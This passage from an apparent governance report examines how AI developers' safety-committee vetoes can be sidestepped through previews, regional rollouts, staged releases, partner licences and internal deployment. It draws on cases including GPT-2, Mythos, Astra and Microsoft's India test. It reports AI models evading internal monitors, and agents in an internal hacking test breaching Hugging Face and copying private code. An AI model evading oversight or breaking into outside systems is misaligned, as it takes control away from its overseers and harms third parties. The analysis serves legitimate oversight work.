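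The EU Act is the strictest of the three, but it applies to the preview only if the country is a member state. In Germany, a free preview counts as a supply in the course of commercial activity because the company runs it as part of its business, and giving two million members of the public access does not count as laboratory testing. If the preview runs only in Brazil, the company has not placed anything on the Union's market.

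| Where the preview runs | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, including New York | Probably a deployment | Probably a deployment | Not on the EU market |
| Germany | Probably a deployment | Probably, if the model has a link to New York | On the EU market |
| Brazil | Probably a deployment | Probably, if the model has a link to New York | Not on the EU market |

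Even where the preview counts as a release, none of these laws lets anyone veto it. A company can satisfy California's reporting rule by publishing its report on the morning of the launch, leaving outsiders no time to read it first. A safety committee whose charter borrowed California's definition would have a fairly broad trigger, but it would also face the same dispute about primary purpose.

### Launching one country at a time

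A regional rollout can avoid an internal veto in much the same way. Suppose a committee must approve any "general release". The company opens its model in New Zealand in March, adds Australia and Canada in April and forty more countries by July. Each time, staff record the change as an expansion of an existing service. By August most of the world has the model, although the company did not make a general release on any single day. Alternatively, the committee might approve a trial in New Zealand, and management might then treat that approval as covering every later country.

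Companies have ordinary reasons to roll out a product region by region. They may be short of computing capacity, or the model may perform badly in some languages. Payment systems, consumer law and privacy law also differ between countries. Google opened its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in about 180 countries that May, but Bard reached the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. The regional rollout gave the regulator time to act before people in Ireland could use Bard.

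There seems to be no documented case of an AI company choosing a country to avoid its own safety committee. The closest is Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India in 2022, where the dispute is mainly about whether a partner's launch needed approval from a joint safety board. The evidence that companies avoid safety review through regional rollouts is therefore weaker than the evidence that they do so through the preview label, and a company's reasons for a rollout can rarely be inferred from its pattern alone.

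Launching an AI model in only one country also does not confine the harm to that country. It reduces the number of people who might misuse the model and may make them easier to trace, but if the model helps with cyberattacks, a user in New Zealand can attack a hospital in Canada on the day the trial opens. By contrast, if a new drug harms people in a regional trial, most of the harm falls on those who took it.

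## How to tell a genuine staged release from a relabelled launch

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, adding users or functions each time. A company that opens an unreviewed model to everyone can also call its launch "stage one", so a safety committee that wants to allow real staged releases needs a way to distinguish them from relabelled launches.

A staged release, like a regional rollout, limits how many people can misuse a dangerous model. It also lets the developer fix problems before they reach everyone. For the preview of GPT-5.6, an earlier 2026 model, OpenAI said it would keep testing the safeguards and would reproduce and fix any jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If the model runs only on servers the developer controls, the developer can also cut off access.

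A small stage can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A stage with 500 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of revealing this, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30,000.

A small group may also include a dangerous user. If each organisation with access has a 1-in-500 chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with 50 organisations and 33 per cent with 200. A developer can reduce this risk by vetting users, but it will then learn little about what criminals would do with the model.

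A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's knowledge.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, is the best-known early example of staging. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (weights). OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version on 20 August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

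Between stages, OpenAI gave larger versions of GPT-2 to outside researchers. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), describes their findings. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the last step added little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

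OpenAI had real questions and waited for answers, but finding no misuse was weak evidence because it could not monitor the copies people had downloaded. It could withhold the next size of the model but could not recall the sizes it had already released. Other people could also publish a model before OpenAI did. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the largest model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

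Solaiman later set out a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It starts with a fully closed model, which only the developer can use. The next levels are gradual or staged release, access through the developer's website, access through a programming interface, and a downloadable model. The last is a fully open model, whose developer also publishes components such as the training data. Openness lets more outsiders study a model but gives the developer less control over misuse. Staged release fits awkwardly as a single level, because a developer can stage a release across several of the others. The step from a programming interface to a download matters most for a veto holder, because nobody can reverse it.

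### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explained in the system card that these abilities could also help attackers, so it gave the model to a few partners, for defensive security work only. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back out of general caution about a technology it did not yet understand.

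Anthropic's partner programme page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AWS offered the model to allow-listed customers in one American region, according to its announcement *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

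On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also made general release conditional on "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which the company had not yet developed.

Anthropic says it released the next model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5, with the government's approval, for a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest version. By default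 they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some security customers are exempt for now.

Anthropic names an approver for only one of these steps, the restoration of Mythos 5. It described the original partner release as its own decision ("we decided") and wrote that its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had not required it to withhold the model from general sale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's published risk analysis, but that is a narrower task than approving a release plan. For the June expansion, Anthropic mentions "close collaboration" with partners, software maintainers and the US government, but does not say they approved it.

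Outsiders also disagreed about when the first stage began. Under the RSP, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model, and it published one on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the launch partners had received the model weeks earlier. Its author saw no principled reason to count access for the 40 additional organisations as public deployment but not access for the launch partners. One commenter replied that a public deployment most naturally means one that the general public can use, in which case even the April release didn't count. Anthropic's own wording doesn't settle the matter, because the system card first describes a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners" and a few pages later states that "the model has not been released".

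### OpenAI's Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warned that Astra might be Critical. The company then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that Astra now refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

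OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers first and then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version was released much faster, going to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September and then to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", as OpenAI planned it (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), businesses got access first so that they could fix their vulnerabilities.

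In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model that researchers had used to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, which runs many servers. OpenAI first gave it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as simulated attacks, and said all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes security products as an important part of the company's plan to increase sales to businesses. OpenAI therefore has a reason to widen access quickly, but also a reason to be careful, since an attack by one of its own customers would damage the product.

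*Path to Astra* doesn't say who approved the release, or who would approve the move from testers to Daybreak Blue. The Safety and Security Committee may have approved both.

### Six criteria

Since intentions are hard to establish, a test for genuine staging should use things that a committee or an auditor can check:

1. The developer has written down a question for the stage to answer. "How do people use the model?" doesn't qualify, because no answer would stop the launch. "Can 200 hired testers get past the cyber safeguards within four weeks?" does.

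2. There is a cap on users and functions, low enough to exclude people who want access. It should count individuals, because one organisation may have 100,000 employees.

3. Somebody monitors the behaviour that the question is about and has the authority to suspend access.

4. The conditions for widening and for stopping are in writing before the stage begins. "Next month" is a date and not a condition.

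5. The developer can really withdraw the model. It has not published the weights or promised customers uninterrupted service.

6. The veto holder has approved the whole plan before the first stage. If it has approved only the first stage, it may be asked about the second when customers already depend on the product.

The last criterion has its own danger, because a committee that approves every stage at the start does so before it has learned anything from the first. The committee should approve the conditions in advance but decide for itself at each stage whether the developer has met them.

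### Mythos Preview, Astra and an invented launch

Suppose a company launches a model called Larch with a "staged release plan". The first stage is open to five million users, although the company's previous model never had more than three million. The company logs every conversation, but nobody is assigned to read the logs. It will widen access unless there is a "confirmed serious incident", and the product team decides which incidents count as confirmed. Contracts guarantee business customers a year of service. The safety committee has approved the first stage, and the plan leaves "subsequent expansion" to management.

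| Criterion | Mythos Preview | Astra, general version | Larch (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | A purpose, but no stated question | None in the launch posts | "How do people use Larch?" |
| Cap | About 50 organisations, then about 200, for defensive work | A limited set of organisations, for days | Higher than demand |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, whenever the model uses tools | Logs that nobody reads |
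| Conditions set in advance | Partly | A timetable | The product team decides |
| Ability to withdraw | Yes | Probably | Blocked by contracts |
| Approval of the whole plan | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | First stage only |

Larch has an entry in every row but meets none of the criteria. Its plan wouldn't have stopped or slowed anything that an ordinary launch would have allowed.

Mythos Preview does well on the criteria that limit harm. Anthropic kept the model from the general public, and the suspension of Mythos 5 showed that it could withdraw a similar model from customers, although it did so on government orders. However, the cap applied only to outsiders, and Anthropic reported that its own staff used the model heavily. The release does worst on decision-making. The restriction was voluntary, so nothing in Anthropic's policy would have prevented it from adding 1,500 organisations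 in June instead of 150.

Astra's general version had an ordinary launch spread over several days, which is too little time to learn much. OpenAI didn't disguise this, since it called the launch a release, published a system card and based its case for safety on the safeguards rather than the stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools, and says that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to. A committee should have reviewed the first day of this launch as thoroughly as a full release. The advanced cyber functions come closer to genuine staging, since OpenAI was still widening early testing of them in November, but *Path to Astra* gave no condition for widening it.

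### When the criteria become paperwork

One objection is that a company can learn to satisfy any list. Staff would copy the question from the last plan, set the cap slightly above expected demand and choose stopping conditions that can't occur. The committee would then have a file that looks better than Larch's but protects nobody, and having it might make the committee less suspicious than having no file.

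Companies will probably give some empty answers, but these are easier to expose than a bare claim that a release is "staged". A committee can ask how many people the cap turned away, which result would have stopped the launch, and who last suspended a stage and why. If a company has run twenty stages and never delayed, narrowed or stopped one, either its models have been unusually safe or its conditions are too weak. Simple procedural failures can also be informative. The LessWrong post doubted that the details of Anthropic's publishing duty mattered much for catastrophic risk, but argued that a company which follows easy rules correctly is more likely to make hard judgements well.

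Requiring approval for each stage delays careful trials, so a company may skip the trial and ask once for permission to launch to everyone. The committee can reduce this risk by requiring less paperwork when a stage is small and easy to reverse. One page might be enough for 50 hired testers using a model on the company's own servers, but releasing the model for download needs a full review even if the company calls it a test.

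## Whether a veto reaches partners, licensees and affiliates

A board committee gets its authority from its own company. It can tell that company's officers to hold a model back, and the board can dismiss officers who launch it anyway. It can't give orders to another company's staff, even if that company has a copy of the same model. The other company has to wait for the committee's approval only if it agreed to in a contract, or if the committee's company controls it and can replace its directors.

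A veto can bind everyone at the developer and still fail to keep the model off the market. Suppose a committee blocks a model's release in March, but a partner received the weights in January under a licence that doesn't mention the committee. The partner can launch the model on its own servers in April, even though the developer's officers have obeyed the committee and nobody has overruled it.

### Resellers, joint ventures and published weights

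Customers who buy access to a developer's model through a cloud reseller sign a contract with the reseller, so the developer's rules apply to them only if the reseller has copied those rules into its own terms. In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the US Defense Department experimented with OpenAI's models that year through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft confirmed that its Azure OpenAI service became available to the US government in 2023, under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. OpenAI dropped the blanket ban in January 2024.

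That was a ban on a type of use, not a safety committee's veto, and OpenAI may have known about the Azure arrangement and accepted it. But a committee's conditions could also fail to reach a reseller's customers. If the committee approves a model "for civilian use only" and the reseller's contract omits that condition, customers who put the model to military use have not broken any promise.

A customer may also receive a different model from the one the committee reviewed. The Intercept (2026) found a contract document that obliged OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" for the Pentagon, defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A Defense Department spokesperson replied that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one. Refusals are one of the main safeguards in an ordinary chatbot. A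 committee that approved the ordinary version has not considered what the model does without them, unless its approval right extends to modified versions.

A developer can normally instruct its subsidiaries and outvote the other owner of a joint venture in which it holds a majority. If ownership is split 50–50, each owner can block a decision but not impose one. The developer's committee might then be able to stop the venture from launching, but only if the developer's representatives on the venture's board vote as the committee wishes. Lenders know a similar problem well, because borrowers have moved valuable assets into subsidiaries that the loan agreement did not restrict.

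A developer can't recall model weights after publishing them, as with GPT-2, and a licence that forbids dangerous uses won't stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. The committee therefore has to decide before publication.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to deal with the partner problem by reviewing models together. Microsoft (2023), in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, wrote that the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) process in 2021. They had agreed to bring any model that met certain capability thresholds to the DSB before its "first release or downstream deployment". Teams from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately and could add its own safeguards.

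This arrangement looks better than most vetoes because it included the partner and its trigger covered more than the developer's own release. The description dates from 2023, so the trigger may have been narrower a year earlier. Neither company appears to have explained what happened if they disagreed.

Microsoft says OpenAI shared its next-generation model with it in the summer of 2022. Later that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India.

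The public first heard of this in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. Kokotajlo, who had the story second-hand, said that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval, that the DSB found out through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling out the product more widely.

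Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was proud of its safety record, but the statement didn't address India.

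Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), so Shaw's denial was wrong about the model. He claimed approval only for the 2023 release, so his statement was not evidence that anyone had approved the test.

Madhyamam's article summarises an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They reported that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

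Journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman gives a similar account. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), citing the book, reports that this was the first deployment of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment and that the independent directors felt blindsided. Three accounts agree that Microsoft lacked approval, although they may rely on some of the same people's memories.

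If OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew about it in advance, but Kokotajlo said that the DSB learned of it afterwards. Both may be true if Microsoft consulted individuals at OpenAI and not the board. The advice may also have been confused with a broader warning. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, but it does not link the warning to India.

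It's also unclear which model was behaving strangely. Fortune (2023) reported that a user had apparently complained on Microsoft's website in November 2022 about a chatbot called Sydney, which Microsoft seems to have tried out in India and Indonesia. But Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models", so the complaint could be about one of those.

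Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the model posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. She is probably right on both points. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 without a catastrophe, although the early version probably lacked some of the later safety training. But a partner that skips a review and faces no consequences learns that the review is optional, and may still believe this when a later model is much more dangerous.

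OpenAI also had a practical reason not to punish Microsoft, which supplied much of its computing power. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed this power to develop commercial products, though "not necessarily" to achieve its mission, the Piedmont Exedra reported. In a video deposition shown to the jury, McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Toner had testified in similar terms about ChatGPT. If the directors could not rely on management to report a partner's breach, they would have struggled to respond to one.

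The India test, in which the partner acted, is separate from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, although some press reports merge them. That dispute concerns what Altman told colleagues at OpenAI about whether the model needed DSB review, as Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described in a deposition reported by Futurism.

The DSB's authority covered Microsoft, which had helped set it up. The veto failed because Microsoft already had the model and could release it without OpenAI's help. A contract that names the partner is therefore only a partial solution if the partner can launch before discussing the contract.

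### Who is a "controlled affiliate"?

The SSC has a narrower basis than the DSB had, because its authority comes from a resolution of OpenAI's nonprofit board rather than from an agreement with Microsoft. The resolution refers to "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". The Corporation is the nonprofit, but the California Attorney General's memorandum doesn't define "controlled affiliates".

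In American corporate practice, a company's affiliates usually include the companies that control it, those it controls, and those under the same controller. Control usually means the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. The word "controlled" presumably limits the phrase to companies below the nonprofit, which would include the PBC and its subsidiaries. A joint venture in which the PBC can outvote its partners is probably covered too, but a 50–50 venture is doubtful.

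Microsoft is almost certainly outside the veto's reach. It held roughly 27 per cent of the PBC after the restructuring, according to Search Engine Journal, but that stake gives OpenAI no influence over Microsoft, only Microsoft some influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury in Musk's case that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Even if a court found that Microsoft controlled the PBC, Microsoft would be a controlling affiliate, not a controlled one.

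The memorandum doesn't apply to Microsoft in any other way. One paragraph limits its terms to its parties, the Attorney General and the nonprofit. Read alone, the paragraph on halting releases could in theory cover a partner's releases, because it doesn't specify whose it means.

The SSC can still use its approval right over the PBC to affect what Microsoft does. Giving Microsoft a new model is an action by the PBC, and the committee could argue that it is a matter of safety. This works well if the PBC is free to say no. But if the PBC has already promised Microsoft the model, a refusal by the committee would force the PBC to either defy the committee or break its contract, unless the contract makes delivery conditional on the committee's approval.

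The committee would therefore need to review the licence before the PBC signs it. The memorandum lists several transactions that require the nonprofit's written approval, including a sale of the PBC's material assets, but licences aren't among them. A very broad licence can have much the same effect as a sale, since the licensee can use the model for years without asking, but the PBC could reasonably say that it still owns everything it owned before.

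### What Microsoft's licence allows

According to OpenAI's announcement, its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft extended Microsoft's intellectual property rights to models and products through 2032. These rights now include models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who decides. As worded, the guardrails seem to apply only to those post-AGI models, though the full contract may contain more.

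Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. This category includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use, according to PPC Land. It excludes model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, to which Microsoft keeps separate rights. Microsoft may therefore have some rights to a model that OpenAI never meant to release and never sought approval to release. Having those rights doesn't mean having a working copy, and the announcement doesn't specify when Microsoft receives one.

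During OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, Nadella told a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" and was "below them, above them, around them", referring to OpenAI. According to The American Bazaar (2026), he explained in court that he had wanted to reassure customers that Microsoft's products would keep working. That was a reasonable promise to make when a supplier seemed about to collapse, but if Microsoft can carry on without OpenAI, it can presumably also carry on when OpenAI's committee wants it to stop.

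The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two months earlier, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. OpenAI now depends less on a single partner, which should make it easier to insist on safety terms in new contracts. But each new distributor is another company the SSC cannot instruct.

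A partner's contract can give the partner a veto over the developer's safety commitments. OpenAI's charter included a promise to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary of his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor, so his account calls for some caution, but an investor that had just committed a large sum had an obvious reason to want this power.

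### Terms that carry a veto to a partner

A developer could include this clause in a partner's licence: "The Partner shall not let anyone outside its own staff use the Model, or any version derived from it, for any purpose including testing, until the Developer's Safety Committee has approved that use in writing." The clause would clearly have prohibited the India test. The words "including testing" prevent an argument about whether previews count as use, and "any version derived from it" would cover a model that the partner had retrained to refuse less.

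It is still only a promise, and Microsoft seems to have disregarded a similar arrangement in 2022. A stricter term would give the partner no access before approval. The developer would keep the weights on its own servers, or deliver them encrypted and keep the key until the committee approved the release. The partner then couldn't launch early, even by mistake, but it also couldn't build a product around the model or help test it in the meantime. A developer might compromise by letting 100 named engineers at the partner use the model on servers that the developer can switch off.

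The committee also needs a right of recall, because it may learn about a danger only after approving the launch. The contract could require the partner to suspend the model within 24 hours of a written notice. The partner must then reserve the right to suspend the model in its own customer contracts. Otherwise, a recall would force it to breach either its contract with the developer or its contracts with customers, and the customers may be more likely to sue.

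Lawyers call it a flow-down when a contract requires one party to pass its duties on to the next. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a cloud company, which supplies it to a software firm, which sells a product to hospitals. If the model runs only on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company can suspend it for everyone. If the software firm has its own copy, a recall works only if the firm has also promised to stop using it. The licence should therefore forbid the cloud company to pass on the weights unless the recipient accepts the same duties, and should make the cloud company liable if it passes them on without that agreement.

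Someone also has to enforce these terms, and the PBC might hesitate to sue a partner that owns a quarter of it and supplies its computing power. By Kokotajlo's account, even the body whose review Microsoft had skipped did nothing. The contract could let the nonprofit enforce the safety terms directly, without relying on the PBC's managers. It could also end the partner's licence for any model launched without approval. That is more useful than damages, which a court might award three years after the launch.

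### Why a partner may refuse

A partner that invests billions of dollars wants to know what it will get and when. If it has promised its customers a product for September, it won't want another company's committee to be able to cancel the launch in August. It may also doubt the committee's motives. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI assistants to businesses, so a safety hold on Microsoft's version could help OpenAI's sales even if the committee acted in good faith.

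Microsoft could add that it reviews products itself, so a second review by OpenAI only causes delay. This is a fair point about competence, since Microsoft knows its own product better than a part-time committee does, but it is weaker on independence. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, for example, is led by its president and chief technology officer, who are part of the management that wants the product to succeed.

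Governments may refuse for a different reason. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports, citing people briefed on the talks, that the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models and rejected Anthropic's requests for more control. Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use the models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems. A developer that insists on a recall right may therefore lose the customer to a rival that doesn't, and the customer will still have a powerful model.

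A partner might accept a weaker version. The committee could hold back a model for up to 60 days, after which the hold would lapse unless an independent expert agreed that the danger was serious. OpenAI and Microsoft have already accepted this kind of arbitration on another question, since an expert panel must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The expert could wrongly let a launch proceed, but that would be an override, which leaves a record of who decided and why.

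## Whether in-house use escapes the veto

A company might finish training a model in January, give it to its own engineers in February and ask its safety committee about a release only in August. If the committee refuses, customers don't get the model, but the engineers keep using it. By November the model may have written much of the code for its successor. Nobody has overridden the veto, yet the company has kept most of the model's value to research.

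Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is common. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Companies may also keep a model in-house permanently. There seems to be no documented case of a company doing so to avoid its safety committee. Staff use can also reveal problems before the public encounters them, as OpenAI's trial of its long-running model did.

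### What a company can do with an unreleased model

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes three differences between in-house and external use. The first is the model's configuration. Companies often give researchers a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request, and may let it run code on company servers or start training runs. The second is access. Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface, while an employee may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. The third is the application, because a company can use the model for work on private user data, business strategy or the design of the next model.

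In-house use can be on a larger scale than anything a customer gets. OpenAI gave the example of a team of 10,000 AI agents it assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

A veto on release still costs the company money, because in-house use brings in no subscriptions. It also removes a large danger by keeping the model away from anonymous criminals. But employees can misuse the model, and a model with access to company systems can do damage on its own. Kwon and Casper add that in-house use is "upstream" of external products, meaning that a company that uses its best model for research is also deciding how soon stronger models will exist. A veto on release comes too late to affect that decision.

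### What the laws cover

Kwon and Casper examined three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026. Their EU analysis includes the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

| Law or bill | Does it cover in-house use? | Gaps that Kwon and Casper found |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | An exemption for scientific research; the developer decides which changes to a model are "material" |
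| California's SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | No definition of "extensively"; no rule on which changes need an updated disclosure between regular reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, explicitly | The same two gaps, and a scope limited to New York |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Not enforceably, because enforcement starts with external release | Regulators can demand a model's code and weights, but must already know which company to investigate |

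California's SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to explain how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. A company with 4,000 employees could argue that use by 300 engineers is not extensive, much as it might argue that a preview is not a release. The law's definition of "deploy" covers only access by outsiders, so the engineers' use would not count as deployment either.

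In-house models also change more gradually than products. A company can retrain one on its own data or connect it to a new system without giving it a new version number, so by June a model may be rather different from the one assessed for safety in March. Customers, journalists and rivals would notice many such changes in a public product, but outsiders see almost nothing of an in-house model. Both states do require confidential summaries of its risks.

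Kwon and Casper think the EU's wording suggests that the AI Act covers in-house use. Pistillo, who examines the Act article by article, calls this "an open question". Article 2(1) supports coverage because it applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying them for a company's own use. The same article can also cover a company outside the Union if people in the Union use its system's output. On a broad reading, a company could fall under the Act if its engineers in California had a model write code for a service that runs in Germany.

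The argument that the EU AI Act doesn't cover in-house use relies mainly on two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that only helps to design its successor might qualify, if work on a commercial product counts as scientific research, but one that also screens job applicants would not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. This does little to settle the dispute, which is partly about whether staff use already counts as putting a system into service.

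Under Recital 97, which guides how courts read the Act's duties for general-purpose models, those duties don't apply to a company's own model if it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that its coding agent fits this description, though a regulator could answer that the agent is essential to the product because it writes it.

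Even if the broad reading prevails, the company would owe assessments and documents. It would not need an independent committee's permission.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers in-house models, but its safeguards vary by type of risk. At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment". At the High level in biology and chemistry, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. At the High level in AI self-improvement, the specific requirement is security controls, which protect the model from intruders and insiders. These controls don't limit how much research the company may do with the model, even though its research ability is what makes in-house use most valuable. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified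 adequate safeguards.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but it covers internal models only for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", such as a model evading the people and systems that monitor it. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly, and gives circumvention of oversight as its one example.

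OpenAI could reply that in-house use is most likely to cause a catastrophe through a model escaping oversight, and that the Preparedness Framework covers the other risks. The newer document is also stricter in one respect, because it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, a far lower threshold than the older document's. But SB 53's penalties would not apply if OpenAI broke a promise about in-house use that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

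Neither document gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a vote on in-house use. The Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to management, and the newer document provides only for showing the SSC material changes to that document. The SSC also oversees model development, so it could presumably ask what staff are doing with a model, but its publicly known halting power applies to releases.

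### Harm before release at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, took internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 AI agents took part in the attack. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A committee that reviews only releases would not have reviewed that model.

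OpenAI was slow to understand what its models were doing. Not For Private Gain's chronology starts in May, when a team noticed odd behaviour among the agents but missed its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". An internal server crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that monitoring had not been running on the model because the company had underestimated it.

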